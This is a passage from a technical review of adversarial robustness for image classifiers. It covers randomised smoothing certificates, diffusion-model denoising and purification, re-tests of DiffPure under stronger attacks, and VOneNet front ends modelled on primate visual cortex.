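(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.4) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)),

or about 0.26. The procedure abstains anyway, because it assumes that all the votes A did not get went to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues found that most of them usually do, so this simplification costs little.

A defender who wants only a prediction, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. If 100 copies split between two classes, the procedure returns the leading class at an error level of 0.001 only if that class has at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that g would have misclassified.

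An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may bring the vote close to even. The true majority is still A, and the certificate makes a wrong answer very unlikely, but it does not prevent the procedure from abstaining when 100 copies are too few to establish that majority.

### The worst-case half-space

Suppose the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" at σ = 0.5, and an attacker shifts the image by a vector δ of length 1. The noisy copies shift by the same vector. The network can be arbitrarily steep, so the proof uses the worst case, which is the network that would lose the most "cat" votes among all those that start with 99%.

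Such a network can label only 1% of the original cloud "dog". To do the most damage, it should choose the points that the shift makes more probable by the largest factor. At a point z, that factor is

exp( δ · (z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. A point 1.5 units away in that direction becomes about 55 times more probable, and a point 0.5 units away in the opposite direction becomes 55 times less probable. The worst network therefore labels everything beyond a flat boundary "dog", with the boundary at right angles to the shift. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests.

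Along the direction of the shift, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary leaves 1% of it on the far side, so it lies 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16, from the image. After the shift it is only 0.16 away, and "cat" still gets about 63% of the vote. For a general shift, the worst-case share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

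The proof assumes nothing about the network's design. The certificate depends only on the vote share, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the black-box property. This property also limits the size of the guarantee, because for any change longer than the radius, some network with the same vote share would change its answer. Proving a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the network.

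Smoothing a linear classifier with two classes doesn't change its predictions, so it doesn't make the classifier more robust. The certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For the linear classifier in the first example of this report, with weights of ±0.01 and a "cat" score of 0.9, that distance is 1.62 in ℓ2 both before and after smoothing.

### A score with a known Lipschitz constant

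*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, if h(x) is the probability that it labels a noisy copy of x "cat", then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

At σ = 0.5 the Lipschitz constant is 2. A vote share of 99% becomes a score of 2.33, and a tie has a score of 0, so the attacker must move the image by at least 2.33/2, or 1.16 again. The calculation divides a margin by the constant, as for a Lipschitz-bounded network, but here the constant comes from the noise instead of the weights.

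The untransformed vote share can fall at its maximum rate only near a tie, and the transformation makes the radius larger by taking this into account. At σ = 0.5, the maximum rate is about 0.8 per unit of distance. Assuming that rate all the way from a vote share of 0.99 to 0.5 would give a radius of only 0.61.

### How sampling limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability at error level α is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and an error level of 0.001, this is about 0.99993, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. A network that gave every image the same label would get the same radius, although no change to the image could alter its output.

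The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies. If the classifier gives a million copies the same label, the radius rises to about 2.17, and reaching 2.5 takes about 24 million. For a given σ and number of copies, certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at a fixed distance.

The guarantee can also fail by chance. With an error level of 0.001, an average of up to ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could receive a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues corrected the lower bound on certified accuracy for these errors on 500 ImageNet images and found that it barely changed.

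### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any network, but an ordinary network usually gives small radii or wrong answers because it was not trained on such noisy images. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 27.7 from the original in ℓ2, some ten times the distance between the closest two images from different classes. The noise therefore takes the image far outside the region covered by the training data. It does not simply turn one class into another, because its direction is random and it typically moves the image by only about 0.5 along any particular direction.

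Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these certified accuracies with a 110-layer network:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

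Increasing the noise level σ allows certification at larger radii but destroys more of the image. The defender has to choose σ before seeing the attack, but published comparisons often obscure this trade-off by taking the best σ separately at each radius. The noise level in training should also match the level used in the vote. In tests at σ = 0.5, a mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much.

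### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Training on random noise does not look for the directions in which the vote is weakest. Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier directly and trained on the results. If F(x)_y is the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class y, their attack maximises

−log E[ F(x + δ + η)_y ]

over changes δ within an ℓ2 budget, with the average taken over the noise η. An earlier attack instead maximised E[ −log F(x + δ + η)_y ], the average loss on noisy copies.

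The order of the logarithm and the average matters. With two classes and two noisy copies, one change to the input might lower the correct class's probability to 0.4 on both copies, so the average is 0.4 and the smoothed answer flips. Another change might leave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.03, which average 0.51, so the answer stays the same. The second change has the higher average loss, about 1.76 compared with 0.92, because the correct class's probability is so low on one copy. An attack that maximises the average loss would therefore choose the second change, which doesn't flip the answer.

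During training, Salman and colleagues used one to eight noisy copies of each image to estimate the gradient, used the gradient to find an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier, and trained the base classifier on noisy versions of that example. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it prepares the network for worst-case changes to a clean image but not for heavy noise. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness by itself, but the voting procedure certifies the resulting network in the usual way.

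### Denoising before classifying

A defender can also remove the noise before classification and so use a network trained on clean images. Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed this in 2020, using denoisers trained for the purpose. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced those denoisers with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover pictures from noisy versions.

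Diffusion models train on images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a smaller a means more noise. To match the noise of randomised smoothing, the defender chooses the level at which

σ² = (1 − a)/a.

For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The defender adds the noise, multiplies the noisy image by √a, runs the denoiser once and classifies the output. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged.

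The table shows certified accuracies that Carlini and colleagues compiled, with the best σ for each radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56.0% | – | 20.0% |
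| Purpose-built denoiser | 41.0% | 19.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – | – |

On ImageNet, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reaches 54.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt certifies deterministically. At a radius of 3, the diffusion denoiser does worse than adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise, the denoiser generates features of another class.

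Better pretrained networks account for part of the gain. The CIFAR-10 classifier was pretrained on a larger image collection. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a certified accuracy of 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, slightly below the result for adversarial training. Fine-tuning this classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images raised the figure to 63.8%, so training on the denoiser's output could largely replace the extra data.

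The range of noise levels used to train the denoiser also affects accuracy. On noisy CIFAR-10 images (σ = 0.5), an ordinary classifier reached 60.1% accuracy after denoising by a model trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

Running the diffusion model once also worked better than its usual many-step process. Each step of that process adds fresh noise, and the model fills in sharp details that may not belong to the original picture. A single step gives a blurrier but more faithful image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise warns that errors accumulate over repeated steps. The added randomness seems to be a large part of the problem, because a sampler that takes many steps without adding noise did better than a single step. At σ = 0.5, this sampler raised one classifier's accuracy on noisy copies from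 64.0% to 73.0%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It denoises the image with a diffusion model, adds a second, local round of smoothing, and uses classifiers already trained for randomised smoothing. The paper reports that certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 rose from 36.0% to 53.0%. The table by Carlini and colleagues includes an earlier method with 39.8% at that radius, so the improvement over the best previous figure may be closer to 13 points than 17.

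### The cost of each answer

Certifying one image takes tens of thousands of runs of the network. On a 2018 consumer graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Denoising adds to this time. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies per second on a data-centre processor, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. For ImageNet they used only 10,000 copies, which lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

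Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Using 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures in 0.15 seconds each with 65% accuracy. Brau and colleagues still regard smoothing's computation and its lack of a deterministic guarantee as strong obstacles to practical use, since a Lipschitz-bounded network gives a certificate in one run.

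### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing certifies a prediction within an ℓ2 ball around the input. The vote share alone is not enough to certify any perturbation outside that ball. For an image with d values, a certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to R/√d.

The maximum radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only about 1.25/255 on ImageNet. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. To certify that radius at σ = 1, the defender would need about 12 billion noisy copies of the image, all classified the same way. A larger σ would require fewer copies, but the base classifier would have to recognise objects through even more noise.

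Higher resolution can partly compensate for this. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an image's width and height double, a defender can double σ and the certified radius by averaging each block of four pixels before classification. The number of values, d, quadruples, so √d also doubles and the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same. This works only if the classifier doesn't need the finer detail. If σ has to stay fixed to preserve that detail, the ℓ∞ guarantee shrinks as √d grows.

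### Classes that lose the vote

Averaging can also stop a classifier from ever predicting a class. Suppose each input is a single number, and the base classifier predicts "dog" between −0.3 and 0.3 and "cat" everywhere else. At σ = 0.5, only 45% of the noisy copies of an input at 0 fall within the "dog" interval, and the share is lower for every other input. The smoothed classifier therefore always predicts "cat", which reduces its accuracy on dogs to zero without reducing its accuracy on cats.

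This is a version of an example that Cohen and colleagues constructed to show how conservative the certificate can be. At the centre, "cat" has 55% of the vote, which gives a certified radius of only 0.06, although no change to the input could alter the answer. The same mechanism could harm real classes whose regions are narrow or surrounded by another class, and the harm would not show up in an average accuracy. A one-dimensional example cannot show how large the effect is for photographs. To measure that, a defender would need to report certified accuracy for each class.

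### Noise without a certificate

Many defences add noise when they classify an image but do not carry out this procedure. Cohen and colleagues mention two earlier defences, by Liu and colleagues and by Cao and Gong, that averaged over random changes in a similar way but did not prove a guarantee. Randomness alone may give little protection, as the 2018 re-test of random resizing and padding showed.

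A certificate requires noise from a known distribution, enough noisy copies to bound the vote share, and a theorem that links this share to a radius. Running the network on only one noisy copy does not show whether the label would have won 99% of the vote or 51%. The theorem applies to noise added to the image. Extending it to noise inside a network, such as the random activity in some models of the visual cortex, also requires a bound on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change.

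## Purifying the input with a diffusion model

Carlini and colleagues placed a diffusion model in front of a classifier to certify a vote over thousands of noisy copies of an image. Purification uses the same kind of model to clean the image once, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result, with no vote or certificate. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

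Purification is an alternative to smoothing the classifier. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to move the input image back towards the natural images on which the classifier is already accurate. The diffusion model trains only on natural images, so the defender doesn't have to choose a norm in advance or retrain the classifier.

### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model normally generates a picture from pure noise. DiffPure starts from the input image x instead and goes only part of the way towards noise:

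1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise, which gives √α · x + √(1 − α) · η, where η is standard normal noise.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards. At each step, its network estimates which small change would make the noisy image more probable, and the sampler applies that change and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

A timestep t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise) determines α. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 on ImageNet. With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 makes α about 0.9. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly five times the 8/255 by which an attacker may change each value.

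### Choosing the noise level

More noise hides the perturbation better but also erases more of the object. Nie and colleagues proved a theorem about each effect. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images move steadily closer together as the noise increases. The second bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original by

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + terms that grow with t*,

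where δ is the attacker's change. This bound limits the damage that purification can do. It never falls below ‖δ‖, so it cannot show that purification removes the perturbation. The first theorem also doesn't say how close the two distributions are at t* = 0.1.

Clean and attacked images may still be easy to tell apart after noise is added, because random noise moves an image only slightly in any one direction. If the attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about ten times the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the attack. A program given the attacker's pattern could easily detect it in the noisy image. DiffPure therefore also relies on the diffusion model to treat the remaining pattern as unnatural and remove it.

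In experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* depended on the attack, so the defender still has to make some assumption about the size of the perturbation.

### Can an attacker steer the purifier?

The argument for purification is that adversarial images lie outside the set of natural images, and an ideal diffusion model returns only natural ones. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, cite a formula by Xiao and colleagues for such a model:

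P(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),

where p(x̂) is the probability density of x̂ among natural images. The exponential favours outputs close to the input, and p makes any output with an adversarial pattern extremely unlikely.

This treats the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker can at best evade. But a real purifier is a neural network that only approximates p, and an attacker can differentiate its output with respect to the input. By following the gradient through the purifier and classifier together, the attacker can search for an input that the purifier itself turns into a misclassified image. Kassis and colleagues prove that such an attack changes the distribution of purified images in the attacker's favour. Their proof describes what the attack optimises, but how much accuracy it removes has to be measured experimentally.

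Even an ideal purifier could fail on some images. If natural pictures of two classes lie close to the input, the attacker can move the input towards the wrong class, and the purifier may then return a natural picture of that class.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset, averaging each gradient over 20 draws of the noise. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 without extra data reached 65.2%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 78.6%. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was between 40.9% and 44.4%, depending on the classifier.

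DiffPure's advantage over adversarial training was greatest for attacks outside the training budget. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 55.0% when the attacker slightly warped the image. A network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

### Approximate gradients

Purifying one image may take a hundred runs of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has, so testers approximated the gradient instead.

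Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising one. The method needs little memory and gives an exact gradient in theory, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver's. Many earlier tests of purifiers, including the 2018 re-test, treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this is a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers, because they make large structured changes even to clean images.

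Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a shorter denoising path, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker still tests the resulting image on the full defence. Under 200 steps of PGD with 20 noise draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with the shorter path. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD here, leaving accuracy at 63.6%.

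The ℓ2 result did not fall. This may be because the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only three or four times the noise's standard deviation along the attacker's direction, while the ℓ∞ budget is ten times.

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed the full gradient with checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during backpropagation, which takes more time but much less memory. With 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.8%. Doubling either the steps or the draws did not strengthen the attack.

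Kassis and colleagues also found errors in earlier checkpointing code. In some programs, rounding probably made the denoising times differ slightly between the forward and backward passes. Others used too few noise draws or left out part of the gradient in purifiers that also use the original image during denoising.

### One purification or many

DiffPure can give the same image different labels on different runs, so its robust accuracy depends on how testers count successes. If an attacked image gets the correct label in 80% of purifications, a test with one purification counts it as robust 80% of the time. A test that takes a majority vote over ten purifications counts it as robust about 97% of the time, and a test that requires all ten to be correct does so about 11% of the time.

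The strictest count suits a spam filter, where an attacker can resubmit the same message until it gets through. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing one purification underestimates the risk from repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues report both the strictest count and the majority vote, and recommend the vote as a better way to deploy the defence.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that evaluations can also understate a defence's robustness. An attack that stops at the first misclassification may have succeeded only through a lucky draw of noise. To check for this, they save the final adversarial images and purify each one 50 more times. Under this check, DiffPure's accuracy against *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, was 61.6%, compared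 with a published 46.9%. The attacks by Kassis and colleagues also stop at the first success, so their figures, especially under the strict count, may include some lucky draws.

The table lists the re-tests of DiffPure. The 2022 figures vary within a dataset because Nie and colleagues used several classifiers.

| Re-test | Dataset and budget | Reported in 2022 | Re-test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
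| Lee and Kim, one purification | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.8% |
| Same | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Same | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.3% | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all of ten correct | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.3% | 17.2% |
| Same, majority of ten | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.3% | 39.5% |
| Same, all of eight correct | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 44.4% | 12.1% |
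| Same, majority of eight | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 44.4% | 29.7% |
| Du and colleagues, 50 purifications | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Same | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| Same | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| Same | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |

For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, every result except the strict count lies between 39% and 47%, although the researchers used different code and attacks. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Lee and Kim ran only 20 attack steps there, and Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, which alone gives their result a sampling error of about 4 or 5 percentage points.

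### Cleaning or randomness

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked how much of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the perturbation and how much from random noise that hides the best attack direction. They gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would use. They tested one version that adds fresh noise at every denoising step and another that adds noise only at the start.

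The two versions kept 47.3% and 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who averaged over ten unknown noise draws. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists accuracies of only 16.8% and 5.0% when the attacker knew all the noise. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss rises steeply in the direction this attacker takes, whereas an adversarially trained network has a flatter loss. They conclude that DiffPure removes perturbations only weakly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise reports that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often suppress or redirect the perturbation.

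A real attacker would not normally know the noise, so these low figures are not DiffPure's robust accuracy under the usual threat model. They do help explain why Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they made the denoising deterministic. In the stronger test by Li and colleagues, accuracy was 45.8% with random denoising and 41.2% with deterministic denoising, so much of the original gap probably arose because the original attack handled randomness poorly.

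### Slowly varying changes

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack without a norm budget. It spreads each change over neighbouring pixels, so the perturbation varies slowly across the image and noise masks it less effectively. To keep the change hard to see, the attack limits LPIPS to 0.05. LPIPS measures perceptual distance using a network's activations.

Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These results are not comparable with those at 8/255, because this attack can change some pixels by more, but they undermine the claim that purification protects against unseen kinds of attack. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was still only 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) applied the same attack to a DiffPure variant with a newer diffusion model and also measured 0.0% accuracy. It reports much better results for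 its own purifier, which treats purification as an optimisation problem.

### Proposed repairs

Some fixes change how much noise the purifier adds. Lee and Kim purify each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combine ten such runs. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, this raised accuracy from 46.8% to 55.8% in their own test, while an adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 66.0%. On ImageNet their method reached 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training, but the test again used only 20 attack steps and approximate gradients. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses a separate noise level for each image.

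Other fixes train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. Li and colleagues train it to turn a noisy attacked image directly into the clean original. Under their full-gradient attack, this improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure. Liu and colleagues also train on perturbations, but first reshape them to resemble Gaussian noise. When the attacker knew all the noise, this raised accuracy from 5.0% to 39.2% for the version with deterministic denoising, but only from 16.8% to 17.1% for the other version. With both methods, the defender again has to choose attacks to train on, which removes part of purification's original appeal.

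*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports 66.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Lee and Kim's protocol, compared with 51.1% for DiffPure. *PurSAMERE* removes the randomness and reports 67.9% under ℓ∞, but its test uses approximate gradients. In tests by Du and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy was 86.1% under an attack with approximate gradients and 41.8% under one with exact gradients. The 66.4% and 67.9% figures are therefore not reliable until someone repeats the tests with exact gradients.

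MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its attack left out the gradient through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell to 25.8% under a majority vote and 2.7% under the strict count.

Combining purification with adversarial training has also given conflicting results. Nie and colleagues found that it improved robustness, but Lee and Kim, using a stronger attack, found that it reduced robustness. One adversarially trained network had 69.0% robust accuracy on its own and 58.2% when DiffPure purified its inputs.

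Newer work has begun to use stricter tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, evaluates its purifier with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws per step. Such tests require a lot of computation, so it uses only 512 images per dataset. Purification is also slow, and Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this makes DiffPure unsuitable for real-time use.

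## Network front ends modelled on the retina and primary visual cortex

In human and monkey vision, an image passes through several stages before the brain recognises an object. The retina samples the scene finely at the point of gaze and coarsely elsewhere. Its signals travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1), where many neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Because people rarely notice adversarial perturbations, some researchers place a model of one of these stages in front of an ordinary network. The front end converts the image into a different set of signals, which the rest of the network learns to classify, whereas a diffusion purifier tries to restore the original image.

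### An early warning

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs and combine them in a strongly nonlinear way. They trained networks whose units saturate, operating on the flat parts of their response curves. On MNIST these networks withstood gradient-based attacks, including iterative targeted ones, without training on adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli attributed this to flat, compressed representations that respond to very few directions of change in the input.

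A saturated unit also has a gradient near zero, which a computer may be unable to represent accurately. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replied that the attacks had failed because the computations had limited numerical precision. Once they stabilised the computations, the attacks succeeded again. Croce and Hein later found the same problem in the network with oversized class scores.

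### How VOneNet works

The best-known front end of this kind is the VOneBlock, a model of macaque V1 that replaces the first block of an ordinary classifier. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced it in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020) and called the combined network a VOneNet.

1. A bank of Gabor filters scans the image. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, so it responds to edges and stripes of a certain width and angle.
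2. The filter outputs feed 256 channels of simple cells and 256 of complex cells. A simple cell keeps a positive filter output and sets a negative one to zero. A complex cell combines the outputs a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, using the sum a² + b².
3. The block adds independent Gaussian noise to every cell's response, with a variance equal to the response.
4. A trained layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the back end expects, and the back end classifies the result.

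Training adjusts only the compression layer and the back end. The filters have fixed angles, stripe widths and sizes, which were drawn at random from distributions measured in macaque V1.

A small shift in a pattern can change a simple cell's response without changing a complex cell's. If a striped pattern moves by a quarter of a cycle, the pair of filter outputs (a, b) might change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A simple cell that uses only the first output drops from 1 to 0, while a complex cell that computes a² + b² stays at 1.

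The noise imitates real neurons, which fire a different number of times each time the same picture appears, with a variance roughly equal to the mean count. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match macaque neurons over 25 milliseconds, which gives a mean of 0.324 spikes. At that mean, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the signal. A single cell is therefore very unreliable, but later layers can pool the block's 512 × 56 × 56 cells, about 1.6 million in total. The noise stays on during both training and use. A VOneNet classifies each image from one noisy run, so it lacks the vote and the theorem that give randomised smoothing its certificate.

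### The correlation that motivated it

Before building the VOneBlock, Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet. They used regression on each network's activations to predict how 102 macaque V1 neurons responded to 450 images of textures and noise. They then measured each network's accuracy under PGD attacks with very small perturbations. Networks whose activations better predicted the neurons' responses were more accurate under attack, with a correlation of 0.85.

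Three of the 30 networks had undergone adversarial training, and they predicted V1 better than all the others. Without them the correlation was still 0.73. With perturbations four times larger, the correlation across all 30 networks was 0.82.

This does not establish that a better match to V1 causes robustness. The VOneBlock explains 37.5% of the variance in the V1 responses, more than any network with standard ImageNet training in the comparison. However, a version without noise explains nearly as much and is far less robust. Dapello and colleagues note this and conclude that the relationship needs much more theoretical work.

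### Results on ImageNet

The table compares a ResNet-50 that has a VOneBlock with three other versions of the same network. The corruption score is the average accuracy on images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
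| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Training on adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The VOneNet is almost as robust to attack as an adversarially trained network, is 9 percentage points more accurate on clean images, and needs no extra computation to train. Adding the VOneBlock also made two other base networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S, more robust.

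The budgets in this test were very small, however. The PGD column averages attacks under three norms, and the ℓ∞ budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255. The adversarially trained network was trained at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, four times the larger of these, so the table does not show how the two defences compare at that budget. Dapello and colleagues accept that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against the attacks it trains on.

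The paper's claim that the VOneNet outperforms the best earlier defences rests on the average of the last two columns, which is 45.6% for the VOneNet and 42.3% for adversarial training. This average is a reasonable measure of general reliability, but it gives ordinary image damage the same weight as deliberate attacks, and the VOneNet's lead comes entirely from the corrupted images.

### Which parts matter

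Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to the full VOneNet.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| No fine-striped filters | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
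| No coarse-striped filters | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Filter settings drawn uniformly | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Without noise, accuracy under PGD falls to about 20.5%, only 4 points above the undefended network. The noise is therefore essential to the defence, but it works much better in combination with the V1 filters. Adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 improved accuracy on attacked and corrupted images by less than half as much as the full VOneBlock did.

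Drawing the filter settings uniformly from the biological range, rather than from the distributions measured in monkeys, made no clear difference to accuracy under attack.

### How the researchers attacked the noisy stage

A defence that depends on noise may simply be giving the attacker poor gradients. Dapello and colleagues took two precautions. They wrote each noisy response as

r + √r · η,

where r is the response without noise and η is a draw from a standard normal distribution. With η held fixed, this is a differentiable function of r, so the gradient can pass back through the noisy stage to the pixels. They also averaged ten such gradients at every step of PGD, the remedy for randomness from the 2018 re-test. Averaging ten draws reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about three.

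The attack passed two basic checks. Larger budgets steadily lowered accuracy until it reached 0%, and many steps did more damage than one.

In a further test, the researchers trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off during both the attack and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Random gradients cannot explain the remaining gain, so training with noise must have changed what the later layers learn. The test does not rule out other kinds of gradient masking.

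### What noise does to the representations

In a follow-up study, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) examined how the noise protects the network. For each image, they recorded two clouds of points at the noisy stage, one from repeated noisy responses to the clean image and the other from responses to many perturbed versions of it. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart and tested it on new points.

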